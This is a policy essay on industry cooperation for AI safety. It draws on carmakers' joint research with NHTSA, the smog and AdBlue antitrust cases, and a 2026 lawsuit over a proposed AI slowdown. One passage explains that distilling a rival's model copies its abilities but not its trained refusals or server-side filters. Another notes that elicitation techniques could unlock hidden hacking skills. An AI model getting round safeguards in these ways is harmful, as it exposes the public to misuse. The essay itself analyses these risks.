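Distillation is one reason the gap is so short. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. A developer opens accounts with a rival's service and sends the rival's model a very large number of prompts.
2. It collects the answers and discards the bad ones.
3. It trains its own model to write similar answers.

A developer that copies from a rival's finished model still needs a capable model to start from and a lot of computing power, but it avoids the expensive search for good answers. OpenAI had to hire contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, while the copying developer gets the benefit of such work for the price of using the service. It does not need to know how the rival trained the model, so keeping the method secret offers little protection.

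American companies forbid distillation of their models. Early in 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed large distillation campaigns against theirs. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, has said that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. Raschka's method puts Kimi K3 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out.

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months. According to Just Security, Meserole said distillation had helped cut that lead to four to six months. The companies Meserole represents have an interest in blaming distillation, and DeepSeek's paper on reasoning shows that Chinese developers also do original research, so it is uncertain how much of the change is due to distillation.

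An AI developer can protect a new model by limiting who uses it, as Anthropic did when it first gave Mythos only to selected partners. Carmakers can't do this, because anyone can buy their cars and take them apart. However, a carmaker that takes apart a rival's braking system still has to redesign its own car and production line to use what it learns, while an AI developer that has collected answers from a rival's model can immediately start training its own model on them.

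### Work plans and legal reviews that take too long

Short lead times are a problem for a consortium that plans its work years ahead. One of the five tasks in CAMP's driver workload project was to take about 15 months, according to Shulman and Deering. After a pilot study with 30 people in autumn 2002, the team planned to test 56 people in a laboratory, 98 on the road and 56 on a track by the end of September 2003, and to analyze the data by December.

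By contrast, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 around the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November. A 15-month study of how people work with Fable 5 would come out long after most users had switched to newer models. CAMP had time to be thorough because drivers reacted to distractions in much the same way in 2003 as in 2002. AI models change much faster, as METR's time horizons show.

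An AI consortium could deal with this by fixing its purpose for several years but its projects for only a few months at a time. CAMP had a little of this flexibility, since it added its communications project a year into its agreement without negotiating a new one. AI partners might agree to develop evaluations and secure test environments for three years, and choose each quarter which ones to work on. They would have to accept that much of what they built would soon be out of date.

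Antitrust review is harder to speed up. Schnabel and Crane argued in Just Security in August 2026 that the usual ways for companies to get legal reassurance are a poor fit for AI research. A company can describe a planned collaboration to the FTC and ask for an advisory opinion, or ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. They note that these reviews often take months. If a rival can match a new model in four months, a consortium that waits that long for permission to study the model's weaknesses may get it after the model is obsolete.

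Schnabel and Crane have a similar complaint about the NCRPA, which depends on a formal contract and so is little help to a researcher with an urgent warning for other companies. Company lawyers don't feel able to approve contact with competitors in advance, and busy researchers may not bother to ask. Small companies have even less time for legal questions. Schnabel and Crane have also proposed legislation on the subject, so they are not neutral, but employees of leading developers have made similar complaints in private.

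The delay that Schnabel and Crane describe comes more from the review letters than from the Act itself. Partners who notify the agencies under the NCRPA do not have to wait for approval. They have 90 days to file after signing a written agreement, and they can begin work in the meantime. A review of several months might be tolerable if it covered three years of work, but it would not help the researcher with the urgent warning.

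Reviews do not have to take months. In March 2020 the two agencies promised to answer requests about Covid-19 public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make a similar promise for AI safety, though companies would still have to prepare the information, and a favorable letter would not stop a private party from suing.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that submitted comments to the agencies, prefers a rule that companies can apply without asking the agencies first. Joint research would be presumed lawful if the partners together have no more than 25 percent of the market. This would suit small AI companies, but the leading developers together probably have a much larger share. ICLE also says the main harm from legal uncertainty is hard to see because it consists of projects that companies narrow, delay or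 never start.

Changing the law takes even longer. In April 2014 the agencies stated that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress did not write a similar protection into law until December 2015, 20 months later. Members of Congress introduced a bill on AI security in July 2026, but even at the same pace it would not become law until 2028.

### When a company gains more by sharing

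A simple model shows how lead time affects a company's decision to share research. Suppose that the research costs C, that n companies could split this cost equally, and that a company working alone would gain b a month from its rivals for T months, until they caught up. The company then spends C and earns bT. If it shares, it spends only C/n but earns nothing from its rivals, because they have the result at the same time. It prefers to share if

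C(1 − 1/n) > bT

The left side is what the company saves by sharing, and the right side is what it would earn by keeping the result to itself. The numbers in the table are invented. Four companies split the $12 million research cost evenly, so each saves $9 million by sharing.

| Monthly gain from working alone (b) | Lead time of 1 month | Lead time of 6 months | Longest lead time at which it shares |
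|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Shares | Shares | No limit |
| $1 million | Shares | Shares | Just under 9 months |
| $5 million | Shares | Refuses | Just under 1.8 months |

The top row represents a test method, such as CAMP's 26 track tests. It brings in no customers, so companies share it no matter how long they could have kept it secret. The bottom row represents a training method that improves the product. With a one-month lead, working alone would earn a company $5 million, less than the $9 million it would save by sharing. With a six-month lead, working alone would earn $30 million, so the company refuses to share.

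In this model, a short lead time makes sharing more attractive. With a lead time of four months, about the size of the open-weight gap, the company will share any method that would earn it less than $2.25 million a month. With a lead time of nine years, like the one in automatic braking, that threshold falls to about $83,000 a month. Speed alone therefore doesn't break the analogy between AI companies and carmakers. The bigger obstacle is that some AI safety methods are worth a lot of money every month, whereas a crash-test dummy is worth almost none.

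Each month of lead may be worth more in AI, because businesses can often switch to a better model by changing a few lines of code, while few people replace their car because a rival's warning system is slightly better. In the example, the car company's lead is 27 times as long as the AI company's, so the two differences would cancel out if a month of lead were worth 27 times as much in AI.

### Waiting for others to do the research

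The model leaves out the company's option of not doing the research at all. In the example with a $5 million monthly gain and a one-month lead time, a company that works alone spends $12 million and earns $5 million, so it loses $7 million. If it shares, it loses $3 million. It will do the research only if some other benefit, such as avoiding lawsuits or preventing a disaster, is worth more to it than the loss.

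ICLE argues that companies spend too little on research because some of the benefit goes to others through published findings, reverse engineering and employees who change jobs. Joint research helps by dividing the cost, and ICLE cites studies of European manufacturers that found companies cooperating on research also tended to spend more on it. Cooperation may not have caused the higher spending, since companies that care more about research may also look for more partners.

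A company may also prefer to stay out of a consortium and pay nothing if it can get the results a month or two later by reading a paper or copying a rival's model. CAMP had less of this problem because the government paid most of the cost. An AI consortium without public money would have to give its members something that outsiders can't easily copy, such as early access to new evaluations or a say in which dangers the partners study first.

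The model also treats every result as safe to share, which is not always true. A carmaker can recall cars with a faulty brake, but nobody can recall a technique after other companies have learned it. If a consortium found a better way to bring out an AI model's hidden hacking skills so that testers could measure them accurately, the same technique would help criminals get those skills out of a downloaded model. Partners in such a project should want the result to spread slowly, even though a long lead time makes companies more likely to keep research to themselves.

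Safeguards may not spread quickly enough. Distillation copies a model's abilities but, as Just Security explains, does not reliably copy the refusals its developer trained into it. It also does not copy filters that run on the developer's servers. A rival can therefore acquire most of a model's skill in a few months without its safeguards. Safety techniques would spread as fast as abilities only if companies deliberately shared them and the companies that distill other developers' models chose to use them.

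## The regulator as convener

A convener brings rivals together, sets the research agenda and monitors the work. The federal government filled that role for the carmakers in CAMP, mostly through NHTSA, which paid part of the cost, helped choose the projects, took part in them and published the results. Unlike most conveners, NHTSA can also turn a research result into a legal requirement for every new car.

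Different organizations could do NHTSA's jobs. A foundation could pay for research and a standards body could publish it, without either having power over anyone. Who could convene AI companies therefore depends on which of those jobs mattered to the carmakers.

### What the government did for CAMP

The money came through cooperative agreements. Under federal law, an agency makes a grant when it intends to leave the recipient mostly alone, and a cooperative agreement when it expects to be substantially involved in the work, so the payments also gave government staff a place in the projects. The government's 65 percent of the 2001 program came to about $13.6 million, or $3.9 million a year. Gardner Web's *DOT Plans $45 Million Grant for Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Research* describes a plan for a later agreement that would give CAMP about $45 million over five years for systems that connect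 cars with the roadside, such as warnings about school zones and sharp curves.

The agency that funds a consortium's research does not have to be the safety regulator. Crash Avoidance Metrics Partners wrote its *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Final Report* (2015), on cars that use radio to follow each other closely, under an agreement with the Federal Highway Administration, which funds roads and does not regulate cars.

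The Department of Transportation, to which both agencies belong, also helped choose the research. Under the $45 million plan, the Federal Highway Administration had to approve each project. In the 2001 program, the collision-warning project included an optional follow-up study, which under Deering's schedule required the agreement of both CAMP and the department.

Government researchers could also look at crashes involving every company's cars. For a project on detecting pedestrians, they analyzed crash records to help NHTSA and the carmakers decide which situations to work on first, according to *Pedestrian Crash Avoidance and Mitigation* from the Volpe Center, the department's research center. Companies choosing by themselves might have started with crashes that hurt their customers rather than pedestrians.

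Government staff saw the work as it happened. The schedules for the first three projects in the 2001 program list nearly 20 briefings and reviews over three and a half years. In November 2001, department staff joined CAMP's engineers in the trial that showed the national driving simulator was not ready. NHTSA owned the simulator and learned about its faults at the same time as the companies.

NHTSA then published CAMP's reports, and anyone could order them from a federal document service, so even a carmaker that had contributed nothing could read how to time a collision warning. The reports carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' and not necessarily NHTSA's, so publishing them did not commit the agency to adopt CAMP's recommendations. Publication probably also reduced the antitrust risk, since rivals can't easily use a public test method to shut out a competitor.

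In its *Crash Avoidance Research Program*, NHTSA says its work includes setting safety goals, writing performance specifications and helping companies bring systems to market. It can also make a specification compulsory, but it does not approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards, and NHTSA tests some of them afterward and can order a recall.

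### Whether the carmakers needed a regulator

Ford and General Motors founded CAMP themselves, so carmakers did not need a regulator to start cooperating. They probably did not need a regulator's money either. If the six companies in the 2001 program had paid for all of it, each would have spent about $1 million a year.

The carmakers could not buy the regulator's opinion of their tests, though. A company that designs a warning system around one test wants some assurance that the government will not later adopt a different one. Early criticism from NHTSA's engineers gave the carmakers some of that assurance at little expense. The agency promised nothing, but it raised its objections while CAMP could still change the experiments.

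In 2016, NHTSA secured a safety pledge from 20 carmakers without writing a rule. Together with the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), it persuaded them to fit automatic braking to at least 95 percent of their new light vehicles. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles with a rated weight of up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds, which added the largest pickups and vans. NHTSA estimated at the time that the pledge would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than a formal rule would.

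The companies have now met both targets, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Only five of the 20 sell the heavier vehicles in the United States. Stellantis, the last of the five to finish, fitted the brakes to every heavier vehicle it built in the year to August 2026.

The pledge set a low standard. A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 miles per hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both. A car that slows from 25 to 15 still crashes, but with 64 percent less energy, because energy is proportional to the square of the speed. IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025.

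It is unclear how much of this the pledge caused, because carmakers had been selling some cars with automatic braking since model year 2006. IIHS was also pushing the companies by rating their cars for buyers. It added a pedestrian test in 2019, and in 2024 it replaced its original braking test with one that runs at higher speeds and uses a motorcycle and a truck trailer as targets as well as a car. Many current systems do far better than the pledge requires. A private body that publishes scores can evidently put pressure on carmakers, although they also knew that NHTSA could write a rule if the pledge failed.

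### The fight over the federal braking standard

NHTSA wrote a rule on automatic emergency braking after Congress ordered one in 2021, and the carmakers fought it. The standard, FMVSS 127, requires a car to stop without touching the vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour. The brakes must also come on automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian. The system must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

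This is much harder than what the carmakers pledged in 2016. A car that brakes at 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 8 meters to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 49 meters from 62. So the system has to identify an obstacle reliably from about six times as far away. If the car brakes for something harmless at that speed, the car behind may hit it.

Toyota, Volkswagen, a small sports-car maker and the carmakers' trade association asked NHTSA to reconsider its rule on automatic emergency braking. The agency gives petitioners 45 days to explain why a rule is impracticable, unreasonable or against the public interest (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The association preferred the European standard, which accepts a system that makes a crash less severe without preventing it. It also pointed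 out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's tests had met the stopping requirements. NHTSA clarified some of the wording in November 2024 but kept the requirement that the system prevent contact.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued in January 2025. In its press release, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), it contrasted the rule with the 2016 partnership and complained that "this time the agency rejected the industry's feedback." Days later a new administration froze recent regulations, and NHTSA (2025) postponed the November changes.

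In late 2026 the standard is still law, though NHTSA wants to move the 2029 deadline to 2031. NHTSA now partly agrees with the industry. In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in poor light. It has also asked for comments on whether the rule is practicable and on the danger of unexpected braking, so more than the date may change. Safety groups object. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension "an unnecessary delay." The group found it especially odd because the department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking.

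Years of joint work gave the carmakers and NHTSA shared ways to test brakes, but they still disagreed about how good the brakes should be. The same would probably happen in AI. Companies and a government agency might agree on how to measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and then fight over the score at which a company may not release the model. But the fight over brakes does not seem to have ended cooperation. PARTS, the data pool that NHTSA co-chairs, published its large study of automatic braking in the same month that the carmakers sued.

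A good convener can also fail to get a result into use. CAMP began work in 2002 on radios that let cars warn each other of danger, and was soon helping to standardize them (Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, 2005). A later phase included Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai-Kia, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Toyota, among others (USDOT/CAMP, *Connected Vehicle Technology Demonstration*). In January 2017 NHTSA proposed requiring the radios in new cars (NHTSA, 2017). A requirement matters more for radios than for brakes because a radio helps only when the other car has one too. If 10 percent of cars have radios, only about 1 percent of encounters between two cars benefit. But in 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, which controls the airwaves, gave more than half of the band reserved for the radios to other uses such as Wi-Fi, and NHTSA withdrew its proposal in 2023. The carmakers and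 NHTSA had spent more than 15 years on a technology that depended on an agency outside their partnership.

### Public bodies that could convene AI companies

The European Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose AI models, and several American states have laws on frontier developers. But no US federal agency can set binding safety standards for AI models the way NHTSA does for cars. The table compares the main candidates with NHTSA.

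| Body | Pays rivals to research together | Helps set the research agenda | Works on tests with companies | Publishes results | Can bind companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | Partly | Yes, if they agree | Some | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Pays outside researchers | Yes | Yes, if they agree | Many | No |
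| European Commission | No | Partly, through a code of practice | It can evaluate models itself | Mainly rules and guidance | Yes |
| California | No | No | No | Incident summaries, from 2027 | Yes, on disclosure |
| Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No | No | No, private auditors would | Mainly companies' own reports | Yes |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the nearest American equivalent of NHTSA's research staff. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement laboratory, and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed separate agreements to let it test major new models before and after release. The agreements also cover joint research on evaluations and on ways to reduce the risks found. Review before release is voluntary, and the center has no power to stop a release.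 Because the agreements are separate, government staff may learn about both companies' models without the companies working together.

In 2024 the institute started a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations, including the leading developers, to help write testing guidelines. A group of that size can collect opinions, but rivals will not discuss unreleased models in front of it. CAMP's early projects each had only two to seven companies. The consortium's members signed cooperative research and development agreements. Unlike CAMP's cooperative agreements, these let a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment but not money.

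The UK AI Security Institute does more of NHTSA's research jobs than any other AI body. It has more than 100 technical staff and tests models before release under voluntary arrangements. In 2024 it tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its American counterpart. It also offers Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, which partly serves AI testers as a standard crash dummy serves carmakers.

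The British institute also raises money for grants to outside researchers. Its Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million from backers that included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Canada's AI safety institute. The carmakers' battery consortium worked in a similar way, with rivals and a government paying somebody else to do the research. Companies can contribute to such a fund without showing each other anything. But the institute cannot order a company to hand over a model, so it depends on the companies' goodwill for the access it needs to do useful work.

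Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it does not depend on developers' goodwill. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict the model's sale in the European Union. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission also has some experience as a convener. Its AI Office brought together nearly 1,000 participants, led by independent experts, to draft a code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, which was published in July 2025, and Meta refused. The process was closer to negotiating a regulation than to joint research, because every company had a reason to argue for lighter duties. The Commission does not appear to have anything like CAMP's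 agreements, under which the government shares the cost of work that rival companies do together.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. From 2027 it must publish anonymous summaries of the incidents, which could become a very small version of the carmakers' pooled crash data. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are also transparency laws, and none of the three makes the state a partner in research.

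Congress is considering a federal version, the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors from both parties. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) explains that the stand-alone bill is drawn from a longer draft called the Great American AI Act. The bill is meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

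The bill would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also need an annual independent audit, and the very largest, probably about five companies, would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously. If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, the department could suspend a model for up to 45 days provisionally, or up to 90 days under a final order. NHTSA's recalls are the nearest equivalent for cars.

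The FRONTIER Act would do little for joint research, however. Its sponsors left out the longer draft's sections on research and development, and the bill provides no money for the new official who would run the system. It would also override the parts of the state laws that cover transparency, audits and incident reports.

House committees had approved 11 AI bills by September 17, 2026, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

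### Whether a standards body would be enough

The best argument for a regulator is that some companies would rather not take part. When a carmaker stayed out of a CAMP project, its cars did not become more dangerous, and it could read the results later. But an AI developer that ignores a shared method for preventing misuse can endanger people who never chose its product. Brookings argues that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest participant and that nobody can enforce it.

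The history of the American electric grid supports this argument. Power companies set up a voluntary council in 1968 to write reliability standards. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken the council's standards. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005. The industry still drafts them through the council's successor, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, but a federal commission approves them and companies can be fined for violations.

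Brookings recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which companies and civil society groups develop the standards and the government supervises the process and checks compliance. This would suit a field where companies know much more than officials. It could also start without Congress. When cybersecurity legislation stalled, President Obama used a 2013 executive order to start a voluntary partnership in which government and industry wrote standards together. Such an order can bring companies together but cannot force reluctant ones to comply.

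Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes much stronger government powers in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The government would require testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. A public agency could do the testing, or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block a model that presented an unacceptable risk.

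Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. NHTSA has never had that power over cars. An FAA for AI would therefore give the government more control over AI releases than it has over new cars. Anthropic already does much of this testing, so the proposal would probably burden it less than some of its rivals, though that does not make the proposal wrong.

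A regulator with that much power might make a poor research partner. A company that finds a dangerous weakness in its model will hesitate to discuss it with the agency that decides whether the model can go on sale. Aviation dealt with this problem by having pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of the FAA, which can. Carmakers likewise send their PARTS data to MITRE, the independent nonprofit, instead of NHTSA. CAMP could work directly with its regulator partly because it studied test methods and ordinary drivers, so a bad result seldom embarrassed any particular company.

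The case for a private body is strongest for work like CAMP's. IIHS has raised braking standards without legal power, and SAE International hosts the driverless-car companies' consortium. A private body can also change a test without federal rulemaking. The braking standard that Congress ordered in 2021 will not bind major carmakers until 2029 at the earliest. Amodei also worries about speed and thinks even the government's recent steps are at least a year behind the technology.

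The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has two advantages that an AI standards body would not automatically have. Insurers fund it because crashes cost them money, so it does not depend on carmakers for its budget. It can also buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking permission. A body that tests AI models before release needs the developer's permission, and if developers also pay its staff, they can weaken it by cutting its funding or withholding models.

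Government money would reduce that dependence, and it would cost little. CAISI or a private standards body could do what NHTSA did for CAMP in writing evaluations and designing secure test environments, if it had a budget for cooperative agreements and a group small enough to work together. It would not need the power to block a release. Incident records would be safer with an independent organization like MITRE. Deciding how dangerous a model may be and enforcing that limit on every developer requires legal authority, and among these public bodies only the European Commission now has much of it.

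A government convener would not remove the antitrust problem, because an official's presence, or even approval, does not by itself make an unlawful agreement between rivals lawful.

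## When joint research becomes joint delay

The carmakers' joint work on smog is the best example of government encouragement that did not protect companies from being sued. The federal government had encouraged the industry to work together on exhaust fumes, which TIME blamed in 1969 for about 60 percent of American air pollution. In January of that year the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. It alleged that they had cooperated since 1953 to keep pollution controls off cars.

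No court decided whether that was true. But the settlement, and a similar European case half a century later, help show where lawful joint research becomes an unlawful agreement. Some AI companies now want to coordinate the pace of model development as well as do safety research together, which brings them much closer to that line than CAMP ever came.

### The smog agreement

A brown haze had stung people's eyes in Los Angeles since the early 1940s. In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a biochemist at the California Institute of Technology, traced it largely to cars. Sunlight turns unburned fuel and nitrogen oxides into ozone, which irritates the lungs. The carmakers agreed in 1953 to study the problem together, and on July 1, 1955, they signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each company use the others' patents on pollution controls.

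Much of the joint work resembled CAMP's. The companies exchanged technical data through a committee of the trade association. An appendix to a later order in the case, the *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), lists well over 100 of the committee's reports. Many are about measurement, such as how to measure nitric oxide in exhaust and whether different laboratories got the same readings.

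The federal judge Manuel Real wrote in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) that the companies had also agreed not to publish their results, or offer a finished device to the public, unless all of them concurred. When Ford told reporters in 1957 about an exhaust device it was testing, the other companies rebuked it, according to Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy*, a history that sides with the carmakers' accusers. CAMP has no such agreement. Members of the driverless-car consortium AVSC can veto its documents, but they cannot stop another member from improving its own cars.

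One of the devices in dispute was a simple tube and valve that sent leaked fuel vapor back into the engine to burn, at a cost to the buyer of $5 to $10. The vapor leaks past the pistons into the crankcase, the compartment below them, and for decades carmakers let it escape through a pipe into the air. This leak made up about a quarter of a car's pollution. Engineers had published the principle behind the device in the 1920s, and Studebaker was offering a conversion kit by about 1936.

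General Motors put the device on its California cars for the 1961 model year, and the whole industry put it on all cars starting with the 1963 models. The Justice Department contended that the companies could have done so a year earlier but agreed to wait. States and cities that sued later alleged longer delays. They said that in most of the country the carmakers had held back an improved version, which closed the crankcase completely, from the 1961 model year until the 1968 model year.

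California law required exhaust controls on new cars a year after the state certified any two devices that worked. The carmakers said they could not equip their 1966 models in time. In June 1964 the state approved four devices, all from companies outside the car industry, and by August 12 the carmakers had promised to meet the deadline. They bought none of the four and instead used their own methods, including engine adjustments that Chrysler had known about since 1957. The Justice Department argued that the carmakers acted only because the outside companies had succeeded.

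The carmakers denied wrongdoing. Their lawyer, Lloyd Cutler, told the court that he knew of no earlier case against an industry for exchanging technology to solve a public health problem. Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage the cooperation the government claimed to want.

Each carmaker had its own reason to go slowly, because pollution controls made a car more expensive and did nothing for its driver. In 1960 a technical expert at Du Pont, the chemical company, wrote that the industry would do whatever it could to postpone exhaust devices. But each company might have delayed on its own, which would have been legal, so the government had to prove that the companies had agreed to delay.

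### Where the settlement drew the line

The government never had to prove its allegations. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without bringing criminal charges. A 1968 Justice Department memorandum, which Congressman Phil Burton revealed in 1971, had recommended a criminal case. The department instead filed a civil suit that asked only for an order against future misconduct. After eight months of negotiation, it settled by consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial, and the carmakers admitted no wrongdoing.

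New York, Los Angeles County and others tried to block the settlement, partly because they wanted treble damages. When the government wins an antitrust trial, private plaintiffs can use the judgment as evidence, but they cannot use a consent decree that way. Judge Jesse Curtis explained this in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970) and rejected the objectors' challenge. He approved the decree in October 1969, and the Supreme Court affirmed it the following March.

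The 1982 order, which replaced the original decree at both sides' request, sets out the line in a few sentences.

| A carmaker could not | A carmaker could |
|---|---|
| Conspire to limit the development, manufacture, installation or sale of pollution controls | Research and develop pollution controls with rivals under an otherwise lawful agreement |
| Agree with another carmaker to delay installation, or to restrict each company's own choice of date | Buy a specific product from a rival, or license its existing patents |
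| Agree not to send regulators a statement of its own about emission or safety standards | Send regulators a joint statement with other carmakers |

If companies speak to the regulator only through a trade association, the regulator learns what the slowest member can manage, so a company that is ahead of the others has to be free to tell the regulator that itself.

The order also made the companies send the Justice Department a copy of certain agreements with other manufacturers, including any that restricted publicity about research. Carmakers could still agree to keep some research quiet, but the government would know about the agreement. The companies also had to license their older pollution patents for free to anyone who asked.

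The order expired in November 1987. The Detroit carmakers' work through USCAR goes back to 1988. The timing may be a coincidence, since the order had always allowed lawful joint research. By then Congress had also passed the 1984 statute that became the NCRPA.

### Why the private suits failed

More than two dozen states and several cities and counties brought suits modeled on the government's. In June 1973 an appeals court ruled that they could not collect damages but could seek other remedies. They wanted the carmakers to pay for fitting pollution controls to old cars, and suggested that the companies also pay for emissions tests and help expand public transport.

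That October Judge Real dismissed 34 of the suits. He assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay installing devices they could readily have made, but he held that antitrust law allows a court only to restore competition. Competition had returned; the plaintiffs themselves conceded that the carmakers were "now competing like crazy." Real said the plaintiffs were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form," because in his view the smog came from selling cars, which was perhaps a public nuisance but not a restraint of trade.

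The ruling shows a gap in antitrust law that matters for AI safety. The people who breathed the smog suffered the main harm, but antitrust law protects competition for the benefit of buyers, so it offered them little. It may be just as unhelpful to a company that restrains competition to protect people who aren't its customers.

### The European diesel case

In July 2021 the European Commission decided case AT.40178, against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. Their engineers had met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by spraying in AdBlue, a urea solution that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. More AdBlue can remove more pollution, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

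Suppose a car uses a liter of AdBlue every 1,000 kilometers and has a 15-liter tank. The driver refills it every 15,000 kilometers, perhaps at a routine service. If the maker doubles the dose to clean the exhaust better, it must either find room for a 30-liter tank or make the driver refill twice as often. A company might still double the dose to win customers who care about clean air, and its rivals would then have to respond.

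The Commission found that the companies had removed the risk that a rival would compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so. Between June 2009 and October 2014 they agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and refill ranges and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue a car would use. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the arrangement. All the companies admitted their part and settled. The case was separate from the one over Volkswagen's defeat device.

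This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without price fixing or division of markets, and it reduced the fines by a further 20 percent for that reason. It also told the companies that it had no concerns about them standardizing the filler neck for AdBlue, discussing quality standards for the fluid and developing dosing software together. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, described the case as one in which "legitimate technical cooperation went wrong."

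The carmakers' offense was agreeing not to do better than the law required, even though their agreement on tank sizes broke no emissions limit. An AI consortium could do the same without meaning to. Suppose its members found that thorough monitoring of AI agents added 10 percent to their computing costs, and settled on a cheaper level that satisfied regulators. Each company would probably be legally safe if it chose that level for itself after seeing the research, but if the companies assured each other that nobody would do more, they would be close to the German carmakers' position.

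### The proposal to slow AI together

In both car cases, companies denied or hid any wish to go slowly, whereas several AI companies have announced one. In mid-2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay about AI systems that might soon design their own successors. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. In July senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

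On September 12, 2026, Amodei published another essay, urging the industry to slow down together so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favorably the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei expected antitrust trouble and asked the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation.

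Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that an agreement to improve the products more slowly than the companies would under competition makes their subscriptions less valuable. They are asking for treble damages and an injunction.

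The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. To show intent, they cite Altman's refusal to wait and a confirmation by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

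The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety worries are fake. They also do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation. They give up little by conceding the last point, because since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected rivals who jointly lobby for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs therefore probably cannot base a claim on the July statement, which was addressed to governments.

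They still have to show that the executives promised something. An agreement can be public and informal, but praising a rival's proposal is not the same as committing to it. They also have to show a loss, and a slowdown is hard to see in the companies' products. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. If the argument about the waiver succeeds, companies will unfortunately learn that asking whether something is lawful can count against them.

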